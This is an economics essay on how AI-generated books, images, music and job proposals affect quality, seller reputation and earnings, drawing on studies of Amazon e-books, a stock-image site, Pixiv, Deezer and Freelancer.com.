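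Sellers outside the blamed group can gain. Non-German carmakers presumably picked up some of the buyers BMW lost, and BMW picked up some of Volkswagen's. China's imports of milk powder rose steeply after 2008 as parents looked for foreign brands, although rising incomes would have increased them anyway. In the working paper, Freedman and colleagues report that a toy recall sometimes lowered demand for other toys in the same brand and sometimes raised it, depending on the toys involved. A market's total sales can therefore hold steady while one group of sellers loses badly.

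A group that advertises its common name deliberately takes on the risk that one member's misconduct will hurt the others. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school INSEAD's magazine, draws that lesson from Volkswagen. National chambers of commerce often promote their country's brand to help firms enter foreign markets, and the magazine advises firms that have long shared a reputation to plan for one of them disgracing it.

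### Which of these conditions hold for AI output?

Sellers of words, pictures and code often share little more than the name of their trade. Someone who needs a contract translated may think of "freelance translators" as a group, and someone who wants a cheap thriller may think of "self-published novels", just as a shopper abroad thinks of Chinese milk. Work is hard to trace when a seller can drop one account and open another. It is even harder to trace when the seller cannot tell which parts of a text a machine produced, much as a dairy cannot trace milk it has mixed from many farms.

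A small business may commission one translation a year, so it has little experience of its own to weigh against a bad story about translators. But someone who reads a novel a week soon learns which writers to trust and can follow them by name. The dairy results for new exporters suggest that beginners without regular customers would lose most in both translation and fiction.

Shocking failure is the condition that AI output meets least often. A mistranslated dosage could kill somebody, but most poor AI work is dull, and people don't report it to regulators. It is unclear how much this matters, because none of these studies compares shocking and mild failures in the same trade. Economists study scandals because their effects are large enough to see in the data, so the measured spillovers are probably larger than usual.

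### What a scandal cannot show about a slow flood

Volkswagen had sold the rigged diesels for years before September 2015, and the German label had not suffered because nobody outside the company knew. The drop in sales measures how buyers reacted to the news, so bad quality that stays hidden produces no drop. Poor AI work may stay hidden for a long time in credence goods such as translations and legal drafting, and in other work buyers may notice it only gradually. In either case, economists have no date from which to measure the damage.

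The usual methods can erase an effect that has no clear starting date. In their preferred estimate, Bai and colleagues allow each industry its own steady trend, so that they do not mistake growth already under way for an effect of the scandal. That is sensible for an event in September 2008. But if buyers' trust in a trade slipped a little every year, the calculation would subtract that decline as part of the trend.

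Finding a comparison group is also difficult. Toyota's cars were a fair comparison for BMW's because Volkswagen's fraud did not affect them, but AI reached writing, illustration, translation and programming within a few years of one another, so no neighbouring trade stayed unchanged. AI also increased the amount of work on sale, whereas the milk scandal did not increase supply. A fall in writers' earnings therefore reflects both lost reputation and competition from the extra work.

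A slow decline could do less damage than a scandal, or more. Buyers would have time to learn which sellers are good, and good sellers would have time to build their own reputations. But there would be no single company like Sanlu to shut down, and no point at which the trade could announce that the problem was over. In Tirole's model, newcomers to a distrusted group recover only after a long run of years without bad work, which cannot begin while bad work keeps arriving.

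Everyday disappointment on eBay is a closer comparison for automated output than any food scare. eBay's public score for a seller was the share of positive ratings among buyers who left a rating. Many unhappy buyers left none, so nearly all sellers looked excellent. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis instead counted positive ratings as a share of all the seller's sales, which they call effective percent positive (EPP), so that a missing rating counted against the seller. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, they then ran an experiment that changed eBay's search ranking so that some buyers, but not a control group, were more likely to see sellers with a high EPP.

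The buyers who saw better sellers were significantly more likely to buy on eBay again. A recession or a change in fashion would have affected both groups alike, so this comparison is more reliable than any based on a scandal. Nosko and Tadelis conclude that people judge the whole site by a single purchase. The experiment does not show how much of the gain went to other sellers, since some buyers probably returned to the same one.

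Wine regions also build their reputations slowly. Because a bottle usually names both the producer and the region, researchers can compare producers who share a region. Castriota and Delmastro's results for Italian wine brands fit the free-riding argument, but a region's good reputation may itself increase sales and attract more growers. Cause and effect are hard to separate without a sudden event that allows a before-and-after comparison.

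Jie Bai, who also worked on the dairy study, studied watermelon sellers in a large Chinese city, where no single scandal lay behind customers' distrust (*Melons as Lemons*, 2021). The sellers knew much more than their customers about which melons were sweet, yet better melons earned no higher price. Bai gave sellers in randomly chosen markets either ordinary stickers, which counterfeiters often copied, or new laser-cut labels to brand their fruit. Sellers with the laser labels began to offer better melons and made more money. After Bai took the labels away, the markets went back to how they were before.

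## What has AI output done to quality and earnings in books, images and music?

AI has lowered the average quality of new e-books but raised the average quality of new pictures on a large stock-image site. In both markets, some people who work without AI have lost sales. So far, this seems to be more because buyers have more works to choose from than because the trade's reputation has suffered. On the music service Deezer, AI generates about half of the tracks uploaded each day, but hardly anyone listens to them.

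### Three times as many e-books

From 2020 to mid-2022, about 100,000 new English-language e-books appeared on Amazon each month. By late 2025 the figure was over 300,000. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) links the growth to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Some kinds of nonfiction grew fastest. The busiest month of 2025 brought nine times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, and five times as many self-help books.

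Reimers and Waldfogel used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to look for AI text in 48,193 of the 1,000-word book previews that Amazon shows to shoppers (*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, May 2026 version). They counted a book as an AI book if Pangram flagged any part of its preview. Pangram classified about 95 per cent of the previews as entirely human or entirely machine-made.

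The share of new books that Pangram identified as AI books was close to zero until the end of 2022, so the detector seldom mistakes human prose for machine prose. The share averaged 23 per cent in 2023, 34 per cent in 2024 and 53 per cent in 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel got similar figures when they calculated what the share would be if AI accounted for all the growth in releases since 2022 and no other releases. This agreement supports the estimates, although Pangram checked only previews and could not detect AI text in later chapters.

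The study had no sales figures for most of these books, so it used the number of reader ratings instead. In older data on e-book sales, the number of ratings correlates fairly well with sales, at 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after seven months, where 1 would be a perfect match. Older books have had more time to collect ratings. To correct for this, the study recorded each book's count in February and April 2026, calculated how fast books of each age gain ratings, and projected each book's total to six years after release.

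On this measure, an AI book gets 61 per cent fewer ratings than a human-written book from the same category and month. AI books also have worse sales ranks, which do not depend on readers leaving ratings, and they score about 0.2 stars lower out of five. Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as whatever makes people buy a book, so a well-written novel that nobody wants counts as low quality. The term "usage", from the newer title, describes this measure better.

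The average new e-book has therefore become worse, as measured by how many people read it. This is quality debasement in the strict sense, but it comes almost entirely from the growing share of AI books. Human-written books released in 2025 did about as well as those released in 2020. If readers had come to expect less of new e-books, they would probably have tried fewer human-written ones too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because ratings don't show what readers paid, and the totals for the newest books are mostly projections.

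Authors have not withdrawn the way good sellers do in a market for lemons. Writers who had published before the AI boom released more books after 2023, and according to Reimers and Waldfogel, their output of books without AI held steady. But writers may keep writing even if they earn less.

### What readers gained

A fall in average quality need not hurt readers, because they choose which books to read. If a category goes from 1,000 new books a month to 2,000, drawn from the same mixture of good and bad, the average stays the same but the hundredth-best book is better than before. Even if the extra books are worse on average, some may be good enough to improve readers' choices.

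In the Amazon categories where releases grew fastest, the top 200 books of the month did not do detectably better than before. Books ranked below them, however, had more readers than books at the same ranks used to have.

Reimers and Waldfogel estimate how AI books changed consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a purchase beyond what they pay. They use a model to infer each book's appeal from its share of readers, then compare the surplus from all the books released in a year with the surplus when the AI books are left out. Two books that appeal to the same reader add less together than the sum of what each would add alone, so the result depends on how readily readers swap one book for another.

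AI books raised the surplus by 0.4 per cent in 2023, 3.3 per cent in 2024 and 7.2 per cent in 2025, when they made up more than half of the year's titles. The 2025 figure drops to 3.2 per cent if readers treat books as closer substitutes than assumed in the model, and rises to 9.8 per cent if they treat them as more distinct. Part of the gain comes from lower prices, as AI books in the sample cost about $8 on average and human-written books about $16.

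Reimers and Waldfogel have lowered their estimate of how much readers gain from AI-era books. The first version of their paper, from January 2026, suggested that these books could eventually raise readers' surplus by a quarter to a half. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from May, gives figures from an intermediate version. In that version, lower quality would have reduced readers' surplus by 13 per cent if the number of books had stayed the same, but the extra books turned this loss into a gain of about 5 per cent. The latest abstract gives no percentage and describes the gain from AI books as modest.

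Even a modest gain is partly an assumption. This kind of model assumes that readers can ignore an additional book without spending time or effort, so the book can never make them worse off. The data determine only the size of the gain. Zhang and Zhang's 2026 model includes a penalty for clutter and can produce a loss. Reimers and Waldfogel suggest that star ratings help readers find suitable books, which is plausible, but they do not measure the time readers spend looking.

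### Novelists who compete with the flood

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at earnings directly in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They took a random sample of 14,419 self-published novels, mostly romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five biggest publishers supplied daily sales figures up to June 2026. The sample leaves out books that practically nobody buys, meaning those whose Amazon sales rank never got better than 1.5 million.

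Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the complete text of each novel through Pangram, an AI-text detector. They classed a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than a quarter of its passages, and light AI text if it flagged fewer. None of the novels included a statement on whether AI had helped to write it.

| | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
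| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light AI text | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial AI text | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These shares cover each book's advance orders, if any, and its first 90 days on sale. Books with substantial AI text make up a smaller share of sales than of titles, and only 10 per cent of the best-selling twentieth of titles. The pattern also holds with a cutoff of half the text instead of a quarter, where such books are 15 per cent of titles and 7 per cent of revenue.

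Some books with substantial AI text sell very well. The most successful earned $643,000 in a year from about 80,000 copies. Such books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by mid-2026. By then they also made up 31 per cent of the books newly entering the top 25 of their genre within the sample.

The study's largest growth figures are partly a result of its sample, which contains no book from before January 2023. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the catalogue of released books grew 38-fold, the number of books selling in a quarter 19-fold, and quarterly revenue 9-fold. But the catalogue would have grown 13-fold even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter. Nor does the revenue figure mean that readers spent nine times as much on novels, because the starting figure leaves out spending on older books.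 Revenue per selling title would also have fallen without AI, as the previous year's novels accumulated and kept selling occasional copies.

Comparing launches avoids this problem because each book's revenue is measured over its first 90 days. Launch revenue per title was lower for books from 2025 than for books from 2023 in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight among books with no AI text. The result for books with no AI text matters more than the overall average, which would fall whenever poorly selling books joined the market, even if no other author earned less.

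### Dilution, distrust or something else?

Human novelists' launches probably became less profitable, but it is harder to say that AI was the cause. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their evidence as observational, and the years and genres they compare differ in many ways besides AI. The number of AI books was already growing in 2024, yet launch revenue rose that year for books with and without AI text before falling in 2025.

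Their best evidence against a general slump is that launch revenue for books with no AI text rose by 35 per cent in fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, the genre where AI text arrived latest and was least common. But this was the only one of eight genres in which human authors did better, and fantasy may have been gaining readers for other reasons. They also show that books with no AI text held about 88 per cent of top-25 places where AI books were scarcest and 63 per cent where they were most common. Some of that drop is arithmetic, because a genre with more AI books will have more of them in its top 25.

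Chakrabarty and colleagues observe lower revenue per book and a smaller market share for books without AI text, and they call both dilution. Distrust could cause both, because disappointed readers could not tell which authors had avoided AI. In that case, readers would spend less on self-published novels overall and perhaps switch to novels from established publishers. The sample cannot show whether they did, because it includes almost no novels from established publishers and no books from before 2023.

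Other evidence favours dilution. Distrust of self-published fiction ought to hurt AI novels at least as much as human ones, but AI novels' share of sales kept growing. Readers who follow authors by name can also drop one pen name and keep buying from others. In genres where more titles belong to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's flat-fee reading subscription, human-written books' lead over AI books in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller. Dilution should be strongest in these genres, because subscribers lose only time on a bad book and every extra title competes for the same borrowing.

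Reimers and Waldfogel found stable ratings for human-written books, which seems at odds with the falling revenue that Chakrabarty and colleagues found. But Reimers and Waldfogel sampled every category of e-book and compared the AI years with 2020 to 2022, while Chakrabarty and colleagues sampled self-published fiction and started in 2023. A novel could also find as many readers as before at a lower price. Individual authors can fare much worse than either average. Dan Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, mentions Jess Michaels, an independent author who has reported a steep drop in sales since ChatGPT became more sophisticated.

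The choice of word has legal consequences in the United States. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 copyright case, Judge Chhabria suggested that an AI company's use of books as training data might be unlawful if the resulting AI books dilute the market for the originals. The authors who sued had not presented evidence of this. Chakrabarty and colleagues offer their study as such evidence. Courts that adopt the theory would have to ask how much human authors lost and whether competition from AI books caused the loss.

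### Pictures with a label and a fixed price

Goldberg and Lam studied one of the largest stock-image sites, where businesses and journalists pay a subscription to use pictures. In December 2022 the site began to let artists sell AI images, but it required labels on them and kept them out of some markets, such as pictures that include brand names. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare the change in markets open to AI with the change in markets closed to it. The studies of books have no such comparison group.

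The newest results appear in the abstract of a talk by Goldberg, in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026).

| Change in markets open to AI | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Quality | +10% | +2% |

Quality here means how well an image is predicted to sell, based on the picture itself. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), an earlier version of the paper with smaller effects on output and sales, attributes the rise in quality among images made without AI to weaker artists leaving. This is the reverse of a market for lemons, where the better sellers leave.

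Sales of images made without AI fell by nearly the same percentage as the number of artists making them, so average sales per artist hardly changed. But if the artists who left had been selling less than average, their departure should have raised the average, so those who stayed probably lost some sales too.

The photographers suffered competition from a substitute, but hardly anything here points to lost reputation. Buyers purchased far more pictures in total, which people who had lost faith in the trade would not do. Labels showed which images AI had made, and the site's staff checked every submission for technical quality, so a bad AI image gave buyers no reason to distrust photographers. The site also charges the same price for every picture, so the price of photographers' work could not have fallen even if buyers had begun to value it less.

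Goldberg and Lam conclude that their results should reduce fears of a market for lemons. That conclusion is fair for a site with compulsory labels and manual review, but the results are weaker evidence about Amazon, where readers of the sampled novels had neither.

The earlier version estimated that the variety of new images rose by 28 to 35 per cent. The 2026 abstract is less positive. It describes AI images as crowded into a narrow range of styles and subjects, which may limit their value to buyers, while artists who work without AI have moved into niches.

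Illustrators on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, reacted in a similar way. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied the site after the company behind NovelAI released an image generator in October 2022 that was unusually good at this style. A month later, AI had made about 22 per cent of new illustrations but only 4 per cent of comics, because the generator was poor at keeping a character consistent from one panel to the next. The researchers could therefore use comic artists as the comparison group.

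Fewer than one in two hundred established artists on Pixiv took up AI. Among the rest, illustrators cut their uploads by 10 per cent relative to comic artists, and those with links to commercial pages, such as paid subscriptions, cut theirs by 14 per cent. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often. Bookmarks bring in no money directly, but artists on Pixiv earn by turning viewers into subscribers, so fewer bookmarks may mean fewer subscribers later.

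The losses were larger for artists who drew characters that AI users also favoured. An illustrator who mostly drew Pokémon, for example, would lose more if AI pictures of Pokémon were especially common. General distrust of illustrators would presumably have hurt them all more evenly. The most exposed illustrators began to avoid the tags that AI users favoured and to draw characters from a wider range of series. Pixiv labels AI posts, though it relies mainly on uploaders to declare them, so Kim and colleagues were probably observing dilution, with attention spread over more pictures. They suggest separate pages for human and AI work and limits on mass uploading.

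### Music that few people play

The French streaming service Deezer has detected AI-generated music since 2025 and regularly publishes figures on it. It receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, a Hungarian news report (PCWPlus, July 2026). Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that such tracks had passed half of daily uploads for the first time.

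Yet AI tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of what people play on Deezer, and as many as 85 per cent of those plays in 2025 may have been fake. Fraudsters upload tracks and have software play them repeatedly to collect royalties. If both figures hold, plays of AI music by real people could make up less than half a per cent of all plays.

Streaming services generally pay musicians from a shared pool according to how often people play their songs, so each fake play takes a little money from everybody else. This harm is separate from dilution and lost reputation. Deezer excludes the manipulated plays it detects from its royalty calculations, so those plays should not reduce what its musicians earn. It has also begun to delete AI tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for six months.

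Deezer works to keep AI music away from listeners, so the low listening figure does not show that people dislike it. The company has excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations, according to Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, a company announcement. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports the company's claim to filter out 99.9 per cent of AI music. AI tracks would presumably have more listeners on a service that recommended them freely.

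Some AI music still reaches listeners' playlists. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) summarises a poll by the research firm Ipsos in which 74 per cent of people who stream music thought they had no fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists. Deezer's internal data show that 57 per cent of its users do have some. If the people polled resemble Deezer's users, at least three in ten have AI music in their playlists without knowing it.

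These listeners are deceived, in the knitters' sense, but probably not disappointed, since people don't usually save songs they dislike. Like a family that enjoyed margarine it had bought as butter, they have no reason to think worse of musicians. In the same survey, 69 per cent of people agreed that fully AI-generated music threatens musicians' livelihoods, but that worry is about competition and doesn't mean they trust musicians less.

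### Is the quality gap closing?

AI books are catching up with human-written ones, but so far mainly because better authors have started to use AI. Reimers and Waldfogel tracked individual authors in eight narrow categories of book. An AI book in these categories collected 89 per cent fewer ratings than a human-written one in 2023, and 78 per cent fewer in 2025.

Much of that gap reflects which authors use AI. More than 40 per cent of books by authors who started after 2022 contain AI text, compared with about 10 per cent of those by returning authors, and among returning authors the less successful ones use it more. To remove this effect, Reimers and Waldfogel compared AI books with other books by the same author. In that comparison, AI books had 35 per cent fewer ratings in 2023 and 29 per cent fewer in 2025.

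Reimers and Waldfogel attribute this smaller narrowing to improvements in the technology. It could equally be due to chance, because the difference between 35 and 29 per cent is well within the margin of error. When they allowed for how many AI books an author had already released, the gap was slightly larger in 2025 than in 2024. Their data also stop at the end of 2025, and AI models have improved a lot since then.

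Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that the gap in revenue between human and AI novels had narrowed because human-written books were earning less. They then measured how much of each book consists of rare phrases, at least five words long, that already occur in a handful of other books. One example is a stomach "flip-flopping like a fish out of water". Among the 200 highest-earning self-published books of each kind, such phrases cover 42 per cent of the text in AI novels and 37 per cent in human-written ones, compared with 19 per cent in award-winning fiction. AI novels with more of these phrases earned more, so their readers evidently do not mind them.

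In principle the gap could close completely. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, reports that readers preferred the output of AI trained this way to the work of expert human writers. But readers who prefer a piece of AI writing in a study may not choose to buy an AI novel, and AI novels on Amazon still sell less than human-written ones.

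Tianxin Zou, Zijun Shi and Yue Wu modelled what would happen if AI tools kept improving, as summarised in the University of Florida's *“AI slop” hurts consumers and creators*. In their model, AI content starts out poor and improves step by step to expert level. While it is middling, beginners use it to flood a platform, which clogs the recommendation system. Consumers then struggle to find good content and professionals struggle to be found, so both are worse off. Once the tools are good enough, consumers get better content, and professionals can use AI to improve work that was already good.

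The harm in the middle stage comes from congestion and can occur even if nobody thinks less of professionals. Zou notes that it would disappear if consumers could tell which work was professional and go straight to it. Consumers may also give up on a platform altogether, which is closer to a loss of reputation, though the reputation lost is the platform's.

In Reimers and Waldfogel's calculation, readers never have to search, so it leaves out a loss that the model allows for. Amazon could therefore be in the middle stage despite a 7 per cent gain in surplus, if the burden of searching outweighs the value of the extra books to readers. Zou thinks that some fields, such as video production, may still be at the slop stage.

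If the quality gap does close, the harm to novelists' reputation should shrink while dilution grows. AI novels that do not disappoint readers give them no reason to distrust other novelists, but a better AI novel is also a closer substitute for a good human one, so it competes more for the same readers. The model's good outcome depends on professionals using AI themselves. A novelist who prefers not to would face more rivals as good as she is, and her income could fall even if readers thought as highly of novelists as before.

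## What happens when polished writing no longer shows who is skilled?

Buyers find it harder to pick out better workers, who then lose jobs to weaker ones even if nobody thinks worse of the trade. On Freelancer.com, an online market for short jobs, clients gave much less weight to well-tailored applications once AI could write them. They paid more attention to applicants' track records, which helps people who already have one.

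### Why a letter can prove anything

Suppose an able programmer and a weak one apply for the same job, and winning it is worth $50 to either of them. Writing a letter that shows a real grasp of the client's problem takes the able programmer $5 worth of time. It would take the weak one $60 worth, because he would have to study the problem first, so he wouldn't write it even if it were certain to win him the job. Since only the able programmer writes such a letter, a client who knows nothing about programming can pick the better applicant by hiring whoever sent one.

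The letter is a costly signal, a visible effort that shows ability because less able people find it harder to make. The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973. The signal works because the letter costs the weak programmer more than the strong one, so a moderate saving for both need not make it useless. If AI halved both costs, the weak programmer could match the letter for $30, but he still wouldn't, because that would give him only an even chance of the job, and that chance is worth $25.

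If AI cuts the cost of writing a tailored letter to almost nothing for both programmers, both send one and the client has to pick at random. The able programmer's average gain from applying falls from $45 to $25, while the weak one's rises from zero to $25. If the price is $100 and the job is worth $200 to the client when done well and $120 when done badly, the client's average gain falls from $100 to $60.

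### What clients paid for tailoring

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this theory on about 61,000 small coding jobs that clients posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. About 212,000 workers sent 2.7 million applications, each consisting of a price and a short written proposal.

Galdin and Silbert measured how well each proposal fitted the job by having a language model answer nine questions about the proposal, scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, English and tone. Galdin and Silbert counted the tailoring questions double and rescaled the total to 0–18. A proposal got no marks for tailoring if it was almost identical to another one by the same worker. On a small sample,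 the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, proposals with the highest scores won jobs at nearly four times the average rate. Workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores, even when Galdin and Silbert compared proposals by the same person. They took only about a minute and a half on average from opening the post to applying, but that effort was still informative to clients. Among workers who got the job, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing it with a five-star rating.

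The score no longer predicted a five-star result in jobs posted after late March 2024. Galdin and Silbert also estimated how large a price cut would help a worker as much as a typical improvement (one standard deviation) in the proposal or in the platform's reputation score.

| | Before ChatGPT | After late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut equal to a better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
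| Price cut equal to a better reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |

The proposals' scores varied more than before, so similarity between proposals doesn't explain why clients lost interest. Clients could still see which proposals were better tailored, but they could infer less about the worker from this. Among proposals from the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer even scored lower.

### A market without the signal

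These comparisons don't show how much harm the loss of the signal did, because AI may also have changed the jobs and the workers. Galdin and Silbert therefore modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, estimating each worker's ability and cost of doing the job from the price and effort the worker chose. They then simulated the same market without written proposals, so that clients could judge workers only by price and visible facts such as reputation and country.

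In the simulation, clients hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Hiring fell most, by 24 per cent, for the able workers who needed the highest pay. Able workers tended to need higher pay, perhaps because they had better offers elsewhere, and without proposals to set them apart they had to compete on price against weaker rivals who charged less.

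The average winning price fell by 5 per cent, and workers as a group were 4 per cent worse off. Clients lost nothing overall, because lower prices made up for weaker work. The total loss was only about 1 per cent, so the main effect was on who got the jobs.

The simulation is an extreme case because it removes the signal completely, whereas clients in 2024 still paid something for a good proposal. It also measures ability by the effort workers put into proposals, so the skills it hides are, by construction, the ones that proposals revealed. Real winning prices fell by about 5 per cent after ChatGPT, from $113 to $108 on average. But all bids fell by nearly as much, and the number of applicants per job doubled, which could explain the drop even if clients lost no information.

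### When the platform supplied the writer

On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com launched, without warning, an AI tool that drafts a proposal in one click. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and clients could not see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) compared workers with and without access, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from three months before the launch to five months after. They measured tailoring by how much the distinctive words in the proposal and the job post overlapped, which is a simpler measure than Galdin and Silbert's.

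Using an AI tool to draft letters to clients raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations, and access to the tool gave the most help to workers who had written generic letters. Workers sent more than three quarters of the AI drafts within a minute of requesting them. In their November 2026 revision, Cui and colleagues report that after the tool's launch the link between tailoring and getting a reply from the client weakened by 52 per cent, and the link between tailoring and getting the job disappeared. Clients who had hired before the launch discounted tailoring more than new clients did.

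Tailoring also lost value for workers who did not use the tool. Its link with getting a reply fell by 70 per cent for letters that the tool had drafted and by 36 per cent for the rest. Some of the rest probably came from ChatGPT, so the second figure may overstate the loss for people who wrote their own. But clients who cannot tell the two kinds apart have to give less weight to tailoring in both, so a worker who still spends ten minutes on a careful letter benefits less from it when others no longer put in that time.

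Effort may still help workers win jobs. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on an AI draft, the chance of winning the job was 0.29 percentage points higher, against an average of 0.44 per cent. But workers may have spent longer on jobs that suited them, which they were more likely to win anyway. If the editing itself helped, it probably did so by adding something other than tailoring, since longer work on AI drafts was associated with lower tailoring scores in Galdin and Silbert's later data.

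### When AI makes skill easier to see

AI does not have to blur the difference between good and bad applicants. In Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the quality of a pitch is a sum:

quality of pitch = effort + expertise + boost from AI + chance

An employer wants to know a worker's expertise but sees only writing that combines it with the boost from AI. How well the writing shows expertise depends on whether experts or novices gain more from that boost.

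Suppose an expert's unaided pitch scores 70 and a novice's scores 50. If AI adds 8 points to the expert's pitch and 25 to the novice's, the scores are 78 and 75, close enough for chance to reverse their order. If it adds 30 to the expert's and 10 to the novice's, the scores are 100 and 60, and the expert is easier to identify than without AI. In theory, AI could help novices so much that weaker pitches would tend to come from experts, though Cowgill and colleagues think this unlikely. If the boost varies from person to person but is unrelated to expertise, it adds noise and makes screening worse.

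In a 2023 experiment, 343 people wrote pitches for jobs or business ideas. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they had not, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing judged how likely each writer was to have worked in the field, knowing whether ChatGPT had been available.

On average, novices gained slightly more from ChatGPT than experts did, and Cowgill and colleagues estimate that screening errors rose by 4 to 9 per cent. The simplest measure of error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance. There is stronger evidence that evaluators became less certain. The amount they were willing to pay for a background check or market research also rose by about $2, from $37.

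Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices, and evaluators became more accurate at judging expertise. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone with a career in education, for example, knows enough of the field's English vocabulary to steer ChatGPT, while a novice with weak English does not. Current models need less steering, so this advantage may have shrunk.

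These effects may be larger or smaller in real hiring. On the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk? (Bo Cowgill Pt. 1)*, Benzell and Fradkin pressed Cowgill on whether people who take online surveys for $12 an hour can count as experts. Cowgill replied that the theory only requires some participants to know more than others, and agreed that the paper is a proof of concept.

Cowgill also suggested using tests that leave good applicants more room to stand out. AI may favour weak applicants partly because many good applicants already score near the top of the usual tests, so only the weak have much room to improve. Fradkin's example of a better test is a data analysis that applicants do at home. AI can raise everybody's report to a decent standard, but someone who knows the subject may use it to do much better.

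### Better letters, no more interviews

An experiment with recruiters gives a different reason why polish may not help applicants. For *Labor Market Signals*, which the *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted in February 2026, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write a cover letter to one of four large firms, such as Philips or PwC. Only some of the students could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the firms, who did not know about the experiment, gave the ChatGPT group better marks, and weaker applicants gained most. But the recruiters were no more willing to interview the ChatGPT group.

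The recruiters cared mainly about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the letter. ChatGPT improved the introductions and conclusions but not the passages on motivation, even though students repeatedly asked it to. It cut grammatical mistakes by 39 per cent but used longer words, so the letters seemed no clearer. The students used GPT-3.5, which is now far out of date, and a current model might well write convincingly about motivation.

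Abbas Nejad and colleagues then showed some of the letters to 401 other recruiters, who did no better than guessing at which writers had used ChatGPT. They estimate, using a model based on both experiments, that the resulting bad matches reduce the labour market's efficiency by up to 0.8 per cent, close to Galdin and Silbert's 1 per cent.

### Fluent papers

Scientists also treat prose as a clue to a paper's quality, especially when deciding quickly whether it deserves a closer look. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025, *Science*) examined papers on three large preprint sites, where researchers post work before journals accept it. Among papers with no sign of AI help, those in more complex language were more likely to appear later in a journal, while among papers with signs of it, those in more complex language were less likely to.

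Complex language is not the same as good prose, and journal acceptance is an imperfect measure of merit. Reviewers may also mark down a paper because it sounds like AI. Still, the result fits the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, in which ChatGPT raised the reading level of pitches by about a third but evaluators' ratings of their quality by only about 4 per cent. Elaborate language no longer requires education or effort, so a reader who wants to know whether a paper is sound has to read the methods.

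### Losing work without losing a good name

Clients can lose the ability to pick out skilled translators by their writing samples without coming to distrust translators in general. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, evaluators thought that 45 per cent of the writers were experienced whether or not ChatGPT had been available, but they were worse at telling which writers were experienced when it had been.

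When polished writing no longer shows who is skilled, weak sellers gain at the expense of able ones, as in Galdin and Silbert's simulation. If the whole trade gets a bad reputation, both groups lose and clients spend less overall. Cui and colleagues found no change in job posts, hiring or pay in the five months after the tool's launch. Five months is a short time, but the finding points more to a lost signal of skill than to a damaged reputation.

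A campaign to improve the image of translators would therefore do little for the translator with the sample page, who needs a way to prove her own skill. If she and other skilled translators give up because they cannot prove it, the trade may become a market for lemons after all.

### Records, tests and trials

Clients on Freelancer.com turned first to track records. Cui and colleagues found that the link between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply grew 22 per cent stronger after the AI tool arrived. The score summarises past jobs and reviews, which are harder to produce than a letter. Its effect on who got the job did not grow, so clients seem to have used it mainly to decide whom to talk to.

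When polished writing no longer shows who is skilled, established workers have an advantage. In Galdin and Silbert's sample from after ChatGPT's release, 84 per cent of the workers who applied had never won a job on the platform. A tailored proposal had been one of the few ways they could stand out. Workers' records may also be a poor substitute for proposals. In Galdin and Silbert's model, everything else clients could see about a worker, including reputation, explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability.

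Freelancer.com is unusual in having so many reviews for employers to rely on instead. Cui and colleagues expect more harm where applicants have no comparable record, as in first jobs and university admissions. Letters in these settings may also show whether an applicant really wants the job or place. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*, applicants need to signal their interest in the job as well as their quality. AI makes it easy to seem interested in many jobs at once.

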